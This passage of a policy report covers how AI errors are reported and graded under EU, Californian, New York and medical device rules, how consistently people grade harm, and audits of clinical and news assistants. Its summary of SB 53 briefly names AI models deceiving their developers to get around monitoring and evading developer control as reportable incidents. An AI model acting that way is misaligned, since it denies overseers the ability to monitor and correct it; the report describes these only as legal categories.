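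It is less clear whether the EU has postponed the reporting duty itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, delayed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The reporting duty, Article 73, is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats it as applicable since 2 August 2026 for many Annex I products.

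The duty covers very little yet, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have not started to apply. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before those rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The most likely reading is that Article 73 is formally in force but will have hardly any effect before December 2027.

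### Everyday assistants and the models behind them

Annex III lists uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A tool that summarizes meetings, answers a shop's customers or gives tax advice would normally fall outside it. A research tool in a private law firm would normally fall outside it too, because the entry on justice covers tools for courts and similar bodies.

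Even within the listed areas, the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision and do not profile people. One of its examples is the translation of initial documents. If an immigration office's translation tool gets a date wrong in an applicant's account, the official may conclude that the applicant is lying. The error could matter a great deal to the applicant even though the system might not count as high-risk.

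The health test in Article 73 would probably never apply to the hospital's assistant. If the assistant is not a medical device, it is unlikely to be high-risk, since Annex III does not list discharge summaries. If it is a device that needs an outside assessment before sale, it is high-risk, but Article 73(10) limits reports about such devices to infringements of fundamental rights. The bleed would then have to be reported under medical device law.

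A separate duty covers the general-purpose models behind many assistants, but only the most capable ones, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the July 2026 amendment did not postpone it.

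A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for violations of fundamental rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must monitor news, research and incident databases, and give users a way to report problems.

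A plausible error can meet this threshold. If a chatbot built on such a model gives a false dose and the user dies after following it, the model's provider would have a strong reason to report the death once it suspected the connection. The provider probably would not have such a reason if the user recovered at home overnight. Neither duty covers an assistant that is built on a smaller model and used for something that is not high-risk. If a company builds its assistant on another developer's large model, only that developer has the Article 55 duty, and it may never hear about the error.

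### California and New York

California's law on the most powerful models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case the report goes to an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds of incident, which are roughly:

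1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

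An ordinary wrong answer does not fit the first or third kind, because nobody has tampered with the weights and the developer still controls the model. It does not fit the fourth either, because it misleads a reader but does not help the model escape its developer's monitoring.

The second kind of incident comes closest to covering a very harmful error, but SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. If an assistant gave wrong dates that led to the deaths of 60 patients in 60 hospitals, the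 total would exceed 50, but the deaths would not come from a single incident or from any of the three kinds of conduct.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version set its own harm thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Both laws can require a report before anyone is harmed, for example when a model deceives its developer, but only for events connected with disasters.

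### Medical device reports

Medical device law comes closer to covering plausible errors, because both the US and the EU require reports of some events that injured nobody. In the US, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when information reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

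FDA guidance treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote". In the hospital example, one of the 60 wrong dates led to a bleed. If the assistant were a device and the bleed counted as a serious injury, the manufacturer would have good reason to report the corrected dates too. But US hospitals only have to report deaths and serious injuries, not malfunctions, so the FDA would learn about the 45 dates the pharmacist corrected only if someone chose to tell the FDA or the manufacturer.

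The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident as one that led, or "might have led or might lead", to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. A wrong date that a pharmacist corrected could therefore be a serious incident under device law, though not under the AI Act. The time limits for reporting are 15 days in general, 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 for a serious public health threat. The regulation also counts user errors that result from a device's ergonomic features as incidents, which might include errors caused by a screen that makes an unchecked draft look like a finished note.

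Device law also allows some repeated problems to be reported in summaries. The EU regulation lets a manufacturer send periodic summaries of similar serious incidents if it has found the root cause and the authorities agree. The FDA accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions for many types of device.

These duties apply only to software that is legally a medical device. US law excludes some administrative and record-keeping software, and some tools that advise professionals who can check the basis of the advice themselves. In the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on whether the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. If two assistants make the same mistake in the same kind of summary, the reporting duties could still differ because the suppliers describe their products differently.

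### When a trend is reportable

Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report some increases in incidents that are not serious individually. A manufacturer has to report a trend when all of these conditions hold:

1. The incidents are not serious, or they are expected side effects.
2. Their frequency or severity has risen by a statistically significant amount above the level that the manufacturer said was foreseeable.
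3. The rise could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and its risks.
4. The incidents have led or may lead to risks that are unacceptable when weighed against the benefits.

The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and must write both into its monitoring plan. It therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a meaningful rise.

Suppose the assistant is a medical device, and its supplier judges that most wrong dates are not serious incidents, because pharmacists normally catch them. The supplier's documentation gives a foreseeable rate of 2 wrong dates per 1,000 summaries, or about 24 in the 12,000 summaries produced over seven months. If errors occur independently, the chance of seeing 35 or more at that rate is about 2%, so the supplier might set 35 as its warning level. The audit found 60, including the one that led to the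 bleed, which the supplier must report separately. If the supplier concludes that the increase makes the risks unacceptable, it must report the trend, even though it did not have to report any of the other 59 errors individually.

This threshold suits diffuse harm better than the others because it depends on the rate rather than the worst single case. It also produces one report about the pattern instead of 59 nearly identical ones.

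However, the rule covers only increases in the error rate, so it misses a rate that has been high from the start. If the supplier had documented a foreseeable rate of 5 per 1,000, it would have expected 60 wrong dates in 12,000 summaries and would have had no increase to report. Regulators therefore need to examine the baseline before relying on the trend.

The count must also be reasonably complete. Without the audit, the supplier might have heard only about the two patients who needed extra tests, and two wrong dates would have looked like a big improvement on the expected 24. If a hospital starts checking summaries more carefully, the number of known errors can rise even if the assistant is no worse. A fair comparison needs the number of summaries and the same method of detection in both periods.

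### Arguments about thresholds based on harm

The main argument for requiring reports only of serious harm is that regulators have limited time. The European Commission describes the threshold as a filter that spares authorities information that needs no action or attention. Pennsylvania's hospitals alone file more than 300,000 patient safety reports a year under a much lower threshold. With a similarly low threshold, a regulator for all high-risk AI in the EU could easily receive more reports than its staff could read.

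Penalties are another reason to require clear evidence of harm. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover. A company facing that fine should be able to tell when it has to report, and a death or hospital admission is easier to establish than an increased risk. But requiring evidence of harm removes only some of the uncertainty. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, and *AI Act Incident Notification* questions how anyone could assess seriousness uniformly.

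If the law requires reports only of serious harm, the regulator learns about a fault only after it has hurt someone, and only if someone has connected the injury to the software. People are unlikely to make that connection when the error was plausible. The threshold may also discourage suppliers from checking outputs, because an audit of 1,000 summaries may uncover an injury that they have to report and might otherwise never have learned about. The Code of Practice reduces this disincentive by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a report can still lead to an investigation.

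The code also makes some use of near misses, which the AI Act does not mention. Companies that sign it must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and may have to revise their safety framework or their report on a model because of them (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). They do not have to report each one. This could help a developer that looks for errors, but a regulator would not see the underlying cases.

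A trend rule seems a better way to handle volume than a very high threshold, at least for errors that an organization can count. Deaths and serious injuries would still need to be reported immediately, and the rule would be of little use for rare errors, where a real increase may be only two or three cases. It also requires a documented error rate for comparison. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels in their instructions, which could supply that rate, but it doesn't require this for most everyday assistants.

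## One error graded on every scale, and how well graders agree

The table grades the hospital's 60 wrong stopping dates under seven schemes. It assumes that the patient who bled recovered after a few days in hospital, and that the bleed came in the fifth month, when the patient was still taking the drug only because of the wrong date. The third column shows what the hospital would record if its audit found the dates but nobody connected the bleed to them until a year later.

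| Scheme | Grade when the cause of the bleed is known | Grade before anyone makes the connection | Is the count of 60 kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP index | 45 B, 12 C, 2 D, 1 F | 45 B, 13 C, 2 D | Yes, if someone files 60 grades |
| AHRQ Common Formats | 45 near misses and 15 incidents, one of them with mild or moderate harm | 45 near misses and 15 incidents without harm | Yes, if someone files 60 reports |
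| NHS England's recording service | One record, moderate physical harm | One record, low physical harm | Only in the free text |
| OECD tiers | One incident and 59 hazards, or one incident for the whole series | 60 hazards, or one for the whole series | Only if each date has its own entry |
| MIT severity scale | One incident, level 2 for physical harm | No grade, or level 1 | No |
| EU AI Act | At most one serious incident | None | No |
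| CVSS 4.0 | Does not apply; 5.3 to 8.7 if forced | The same | No |

### What the grades measure

NCC MERP assigns each error a letter based on whether it reached the patient and what effect it had. The two D grades assume that the extra blood tests found nothing wrong. All the errors are still recorded, but a hospital that looks only at categories E to I will find just one.

The AHRQ, NHS England and MIT scales measure the outcome for the patient, but they place some boundaries differently. The two patients who needed extra blood tests had "no harm" on the NCC MERP index, but NHS England would call this low harm because the patients needed extra observation. The bleed is mild or moderate on AHRQ's scale, depending on how the reporter judges the patient's loss of function. It is moderate on NHS England's scale because the patient spent less than two weeks in hospital.

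On the MIT scale, an injury that needs a hospital stay but kills nobody is probably level 2, "minor". The tracker would probably grade the seven months as one incident, the kind of continuous episode that *Whose Risks Count?* counts once. Of the tracker's ratings that Giudici and colleagues describe, indirect harm seems to fit the bleed, because the date caused harm only through people acting on it.

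The OECD's tiers first separate actual harm from potential harm, so the bleed is an incident and the corrected dates are hazards. The AI Act's "serious incident" is a legal category with no severity levels. The bleed qualifies only if the Act covers the assistant, and the other 59 dates get no grade under it.

### Forcing a CVSS score

To score the wrong date with CVSS, an analyst has to invent an attacker. Suppose the analyst assumes the attacker can work over the internet, with no login, no defenses to overcome and no help from anyone. The only damage is a high loss of integrity, because the summary is no longer true. With these inputs, the official CVSS 4.0 calculator gives a score of 8.7, near the top of the "high" band.

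The score falls to 7.1 if the analyst counts the doctor who reads the summary as a user whose involvement the attack requires. It falls to 5.3, or "medium", if the analyst also treats one wrong date as a low loss of integrity, though the patient's risk is the same in all three cases.

Much of the score reflects how easy an attack would be, but there was no attack. The score would also be the same if the assistant got every date wrong instead of one in 200. A hospital that entered the date error in its list of software flaws at 8.7 might fix it before a real security hole that scored 7.5, without evidence that the date error was more dangerous.

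### A year's delay

When someone connects the bleed to the summary a year later, one grade changes from C to F and one OECD classification changes from hazard to incident. In England, the harm grade rises from low to moderate, which triggers the duty to tell the patient. Under the AI Act, the 15-day reporting period would start only once that connection is made.

The forced CVSS score does not change, because it measured possible damage from the start. An advantage of grading potential harm is that the hospital can give the error a high grade without waiting for an injury or for someone to trace one to it.

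The delay also distorts yearly figures if the hospital never revises them after publication. The first year will show no harmful errors from the assistant, and an F entered under the second year would make the assistant look more dangerous than before, even if the supplier had already fixed it.

### How researchers measure agreement

These grades depend on everyone applying a scale in the same way. Researchers test this by giving several people the same cases and calculating kappa, a statistic that compares the graders' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

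Suppose two nurses each sort 100 events and mark five as harmful. They agree that 92 are harmless and two are harmful, so they agree on 94% of all events, but on only two of the eight that at least one of them marked as harmful. If each had picked five events at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5%. Their agreement is 3.5 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 9.5, which gives a kappa of 0.37.

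The same gap appears in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, where raters graded the clinical risk of 110 chatbot answers to questions about vascular disease and surgery. The raters agreed on 98.2% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.491 because nearly all the answers received the same grade. The uncertainty range for kappa ran from just below zero to 1, so the study cannot show whether the raters would agree about dangerous answers.

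Kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 are commonly called "fair", those up to 0.60 "moderate" and those up to 0.80 "substantial". A weighted kappa gives partial credit when two grades are close. Values from different studies are only roughly comparable, because they depend on the mix of cases and the number of levels in the grading scale.

### Agreement on medical scales

Graders agree fairly well when they use the NCC MERP index. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of a medication error database graded 27 written scenarios. Kappa was 0.61 (uncertainty range 0.41 to 0.81). The researchers randomly gave participants the index alone, a paper flowchart or a computerized one, and the flowcharts made no difference. When the researchers merged the index's nine categories into six, kappa rose to 0.74.

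AHRQ's harm scale produced somewhat lower agreement. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports two surveys of hospital quality and safety managers, one for each version of the scale. Kappa was 0.51 for the older version and 0.47 for the newer one, though more experienced raters reached 0.58 on the newer one. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same level. Users of the older version confused "injury limited to additional treatment" with "temporary harm". The newer version replaced those levels, but its users had trouble separating moderate harm from mild or severe harm.

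Nurses who file reports may agree less with each other than the managers who review those reports do. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals to grade nine scenarios, using levels adapted from the NCC MERP index. Agreement (kappa) was 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for its duration.

One of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, a mislabeled specimen, resembles a plausible error because a wrong label can look as normal as a right one. Of the 287 nurses, 110 graded it as moderate harm, 66 as severe harm and 103 as a "sentinel event", the level for an error that may have contributed to a death. They agreed more about surgery on the wrong part of the body, which 203 graded as a "sentinel event". Lee and colleagues suggest that the nurses disagreed because they lacked training in harm assessment.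 Nearly all had received some patient safety training, but only 63% said it had covered the grades and criteria for reporting.

Low agreement matters because hospitals use these grades to decide what to investigate. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used 101,239 reports from a Canadian health system where a committee makes the final decision on severity. Ranking a test set by the severity that the original reporters had entered put 41% of the events the committee considered highly severe in the top 200. A language model trained on the committee's past decisions put 83% there. But the committee had reviewed only 2,675 of the reports, and the researchers assumed that none of the others were highly severe. A silent error with a dull description could therefore count as correctly ranked low even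 though the committee had never reviewed it.

### Agreement on CVSS

Security analysts also disagree, even about common flaws. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023). Each person scored four written descriptions of flaws using version 3.1, the predecessor of the version used above.

In one flaw, an attacker plants code on a website and it runs when somebody visits the page. The analysts had to decide whether the visit counts as user interaction. According to the official examples, it does, but only 58% chose that answer, and agreement was barely better than chance. The forced score for the wrong date has the same problem, since it depends on whether reading a summary counts as taking part in an attack.

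The analysts also split about 60 to 40 on whether damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, whichever flaw they were scoring. (Version 4.0 replaced this metric with separate ones for damage to other systems.)

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band than before. For individual flaws, the share who changed bands ranged from about a third to over half. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Analysts who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but 30% of the sample had never read them.

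Some of the test cases were weaknesses that do no damage on their own, such as a web server that reveals its version number. CVSS also fit these cases poorly, and some participants thought they should score zero. One participant entered false answers until the calculator produced a score that seemed right. An analyst who had to score a wrong date could easily do the same, and readers would think the score had been measured.

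### Rating the potential harm of AI answers

Physicians can agree well about medical advice when the task is narrow. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a panel rated possible actions in medical consultations for the harm of doing the wrong thing and of leaving out the right one, and the researchers used those ratings to score AI recommendations. Across 12,747 annotations, the raters agreed perfectly or almost perfectly in 84% of cases. Agreement on whether an action was appropriate was 95.5%. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, so they are not comparable with kappa.

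How a study resolves the remaining disagreements can change its results. *First, do NOHARM* counted a recommendation as severe only if the raters were unanimous, and otherwise lowered it one level. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded deliberately wrong suggestions that the researchers used to mislead AI models. A second clinician graded 114 of them, and the researchers kept the more severe grade whenever the two differed. An error that one doctor considers severe and another considers moderate is moderate under the first rule and severe under the second, so comparing the share of "severe" errors in the two studies would be misleading.

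Clinicians sometimes disagree by more than one level. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated how chatbots handled conversations about suicide risk. Overall reliability was good, at 0.77 on a chance-corrected measure. But in the most common type of disagreement, which accounted for 63 of the 229, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm".

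Agreeing that an answer is wrong also seems easier than agreeing on how much harm it could do. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) used one AI model to judge answers about eye disease and a second to check the first. Over 1,500 paired judgments, kappa for agreement between the two models was 0.856 on accuracy, 0.599 on whether there was any harm and 0.369 on its severity. Both judges were models, so the figures may not apply to physicians. If people show the same pattern, a hospital can trust its count of 60 wrong dates more than its harm grades for them, because anyone can check a date against the chart.

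### Checks on the MIT tool

A language model grades incidents for the MIT tracker, so the tracker's developers compared its grades with human judgments. Mylius reported in April 2025 that spot checks suggested the two differed by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The scale then ran from 0 to 10, so that difference meant less than it would on today's five levels. Differences were more common for qualitative categories than for those with numerical limits. A few incidents had much larger differences, some of which he attributed to sparse or inconsistent reports.

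The MIT AI Risk Initiative published a more formal test in June 2026. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents and graded the severity of ten kinds of harm in each, giving 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement was "fair", with a weighted kappa of 0.31.

This is a low standard, because if two experts agree only fairly well, a model can match that level and still misgrade many incidents. The comparison also favors the models somewhat, because consensus grades probably contain fewer careless mistakes than one person's first attempt.

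A good match with the consensus did not guarantee repeatable results either. Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most clearly beat the human figure for severity, but it was the least consistent when the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents. Its consistency averaged 69% across all the classifications tested, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. Until the Initiative completes the larger study it plans, a difference of one level between two incidents is weak evidence that one was worse.

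### Missing facts, vague levels and hindsight

Missing facts explain part of the disagreement. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which editors at the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severities because they had incomplete information. In the CVSS survey, participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge the damage, but only eight times that they lacked the context to judge where an attack could come from. Missing facts are likely to be a bigger problem for plausible errors than for most, since a report may describe the incorrect output without saying whether anyone acted on it.

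But people also disagree when they all read the same written scenario, and the CVSS participants changed their own answers without receiving any new facts. Vague boundaries between levels are a likely cause. The AHRQ surveys support this, because most of the confusion was between neighboring levels and moved when the levels changed. Merging categories also raised agreement on the NCC MERP index, although some increase is expected when graders have fewer categories to choose from. A hospital that reduces its scale to "serious" and "not serious" will get more consistent grades, but the grades will no longer distinguish a week in hospital from a death.

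None of these studies tests hindsight directly. Researchers could do so by giving all graders the same summary with a wrong date and telling only half of them that the patient later bled. Some researchers take precautions against hindsight. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, a study of errors in orders for feeding children through a vein, three outside specialists graded the errors without knowing how the patients had fared. Hindsight cannot explain the changed CVSS scores, because the participants learned of no later attack. It could matter more for errors found late, because the investigator often knows about the injury before finding the error.

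### Actual and potential harm

Potential harm is probably harder to grade than actual harm, though the evidence is limited. In *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*, Kunac, Reith and colleagues had three health professionals review suspected drug-related events among children in hospital. Kappa was 0.73 for whether a drug had harmed a child, but 0.20 for whether an event was a potential harm.

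Those figures measure agreement on whether harm had occurred or could have occurred, not on how serious it was. When Kunac and colleagues asked the reviewers to rate the seriousness of actual and potential harm on seven levels, agreement was poor, with kappa between 0.06 and 0.34. Kappa reached 0.50 when they reduced the levels to serious and not serious. Even actual harm may therefore be hard to place on a scale with many levels.

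*Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system* similarly found that pharmacists classifying drug-related problems with the system agreed more on whether a problem had been resolved (kappa 0.86) than on its severity (kappa 0.42). The researchers thought agreement on severity was lower because judging clinical impact is subjective, particularly for problems that had not yet caused symptoms or harm.

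But ratings of potential harm can be reliable. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, raters coded the safety of 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease with a kappa of 0.854. The same study suggests that averaging can help when individual ratings are less reliable. For accuracy, a single rater's score had a reliability of 0.647, while the average of five raters' scores reached 0.902. Averaging suits numerical scores better than letter grades, and it cannot correct a misunderstanding that all the raters share.

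Graders also need a rule for which potential outcome to consider. The specialists in the study of children's feeding orders used the NCC MERP index but assumed that every error had reached the patient, so they left out categories A and B. The hospital could regrade the 45 dates that the pharmacist corrected in the same way. If those dates had turned out like the 15 that reached patients, they would have produced 36 Cs, six Ds and three Fs. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single bleed, and it would be too low if the pharmacist was more careful with high-risk patients.

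A grader who goes by the most likely outcome of a single date would choose C. One who goes by the worst outcome seen so far would choose F, and one who goes by the worst that could reasonably happen would choose I, because a bleed can be fatal. All three could agree on all the facts and on what each letter means, so more training on the scale would not bring their grades together unless it also covered which outcome to grade.

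## How often plausible errors occur and get past reviewers

People can only grade errors that someone has found, so the best evidence of how common plausible errors are comes from actively looking for them. Researchers have done this in unusual depth at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. They examined an AI assistant's advice, the notes clinicians wrote after reading it, and what happened to patients.

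Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and can diagnose and prescribe without a physician. In February 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool in the records system. When a clinician clicks a button, the tool sends the patient's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returns suggestions about diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the clinician can use or ignore.

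### Harmful advice in the notes

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample of consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of them, comparing the clinician's first notes, the tool's advice and the final notes. Advice counted as harmful if, for example, it contained a wrong diagnosis, an unsuitable drug or an unsafe dose, or left out a critical alternative diagnosis.

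The reviewers found harmful advice in 115 consultations, or 7.8%. They considered the safety concern major in 37 cases and minor in 78. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67. They did not act on it in the other 48.

Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations over those three months. If the sample's rates applied to all of them, about 2,900 included harmful advice, and in about 1,700 that advice ended up in the notes. The rates may not apply so widely, because the reviewers assessed only the tool's longest form of advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that Penda's clinicians eventually abandoned that form almost completely in favor of a summary.

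The clinicians' own first notes had more problems than the tool's advice. Reviewers had a safety concern about 547 (37%) of the notes and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137. The advice removed or reduced the risk in 118 consultations.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice (58% against 22%), but the real gap may be smaller. When the researchers reexamined the major cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing after such an endorsement could appear to have followed harmful advice, even though the mistake came before the advice. One reviewer also accounted for 10 of the 37 major cases.

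The rate depends heavily on who does the checking. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe an earlier audit of the same version of the tool. Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about 3 in 10,000. The way clinicians used the tool may have changed between the audits, but the two teams probably also applied different standards of harm. (Physicians who rated Penda's notes for a later study agreed only fairly well about which ones contained errors.)

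Penda's quality team also searched follow-up records and incident reports for the 115 consultations with harmful advice, and found no patient who had come to harm. This is only limited reassurance, because a patient who got worse and went to a different clinic might not appear in either source.

### Patients treated with and without the tool

In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version that runs in the background. It shows a green check mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for critical ones. Penda first gave it to half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part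 in the analysis.

The published reductions imply a clinically meaningful treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Penda recorded 12 patient safety reports during the study's ten weeks.

A later randomized trial ran from April to July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a life-threatening event.

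Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These are raw rates, and the groups had different mixes of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, meaning lower odds of failure with the tool. The uncertainty range of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. Independent reviewers examined the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and attributed none to the tool.

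An expert panel also checked 1,000 pieces of advice from the trial and judged 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This rate is not comparable with the earlier 7.8%, because all 1,000 came with a red alert. The sample therefore leaves out consultations in which the tool failed to flag a problem.

### Why the audit and the trial do not conflict

The audit of 1,469 consultations measured how often the tool gave harmful advice and how often that advice reached the notes. It had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients would have done better without the tool. The trial measured the tool's overall effect on patients, in which the benefits of helpful advice can offset the effects of harmful advice.

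If the audit's rates had applied to the 4,693 patients in the trial's tool group, about 214 would have had harmful advice in their notes, and the tool would have reduced an existing risk for about 377. If one in 20 of these risks leads to treatment failure when nobody removes it, the tool would have caused about 11 failures and prevented about 19. That is a net reduction of eight failures, or less than 2 per 1,000 patients.

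The trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. Its estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, and the researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate. Plausible errors could have hurt the 11 people in this illustration without the trial finding a significant difference.

The trial also tested a newer version of the tool than the audit. Fourteen days is too short for some harms to appear, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial gives little information about rare severe harm. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial is good evidence that the tool did not greatly change the rate of treatment failure, but the audit is better evidence of the kinds of error the tool makes.

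Few other tools have had both kinds of study. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies from North America and Europe. Only two specified safety outcomes in advance, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

### Audits of medical advice, summaries and news

Most other audits examine only the output. The table compares the Kenyan audit with four of them. *First, do NOHARM* tested medical advice, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested answers about news. The other two, from Kornblith and Yesil, concern hospital summaries.

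| Audit | Sample | What counts as serious here | Share judged serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenyan clinics | 1,469 consultations | A major safety concern about the advice | 2.5% of consultations |
| *First, do NOHARM* | 100 cases, put to 20 language models and 4 clinical tools | An error that three physicians unanimously rated severe | 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model |
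| EBU | 2,709 news answers | A "significant issue" on at least one of five criteria, in a journalist's judgment | 45% of answers |
| Kornblith, emergency visits | 100 summaries by GPT-4 | Potential harm of 4 or more out of 7 | 3 errors in all |
| Yesil, London hospitals | 1,294 discharge summaries | Potential harm score of 3 or more | 26.2% of AI drafts, 45.1% of clinicians' own |

The cases in *First, do NOHARM* came from written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice, with some details changed by physicians to protect patients' identities. Physicians rated the possible actions from 1 (taking the action could do severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could do severe harm). AI models then matched each system's answer against these ratings. Clinical tools that search medical literature before answering had the lowest error rates.

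For comparison, the researchers calculated that recommending nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model they tested did better. Their figures assume that a doctor follows the answer as if it were complete, so they measure what could go wrong if nobody checks the answer or adds to it.

Some audits use patients' own questions instead of doctors'. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that tested four models, all now old, on 222 patient questions. The study found that 5% to 13% of responses were unsafe.

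For the news audit, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to an unrelated newspaper video.

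The 45% reflects the choice of questions as well as the quality of the assistants. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The graders also worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, although they judged each answer on stated criteria.

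A reader can discover a sourcing error by opening the link, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

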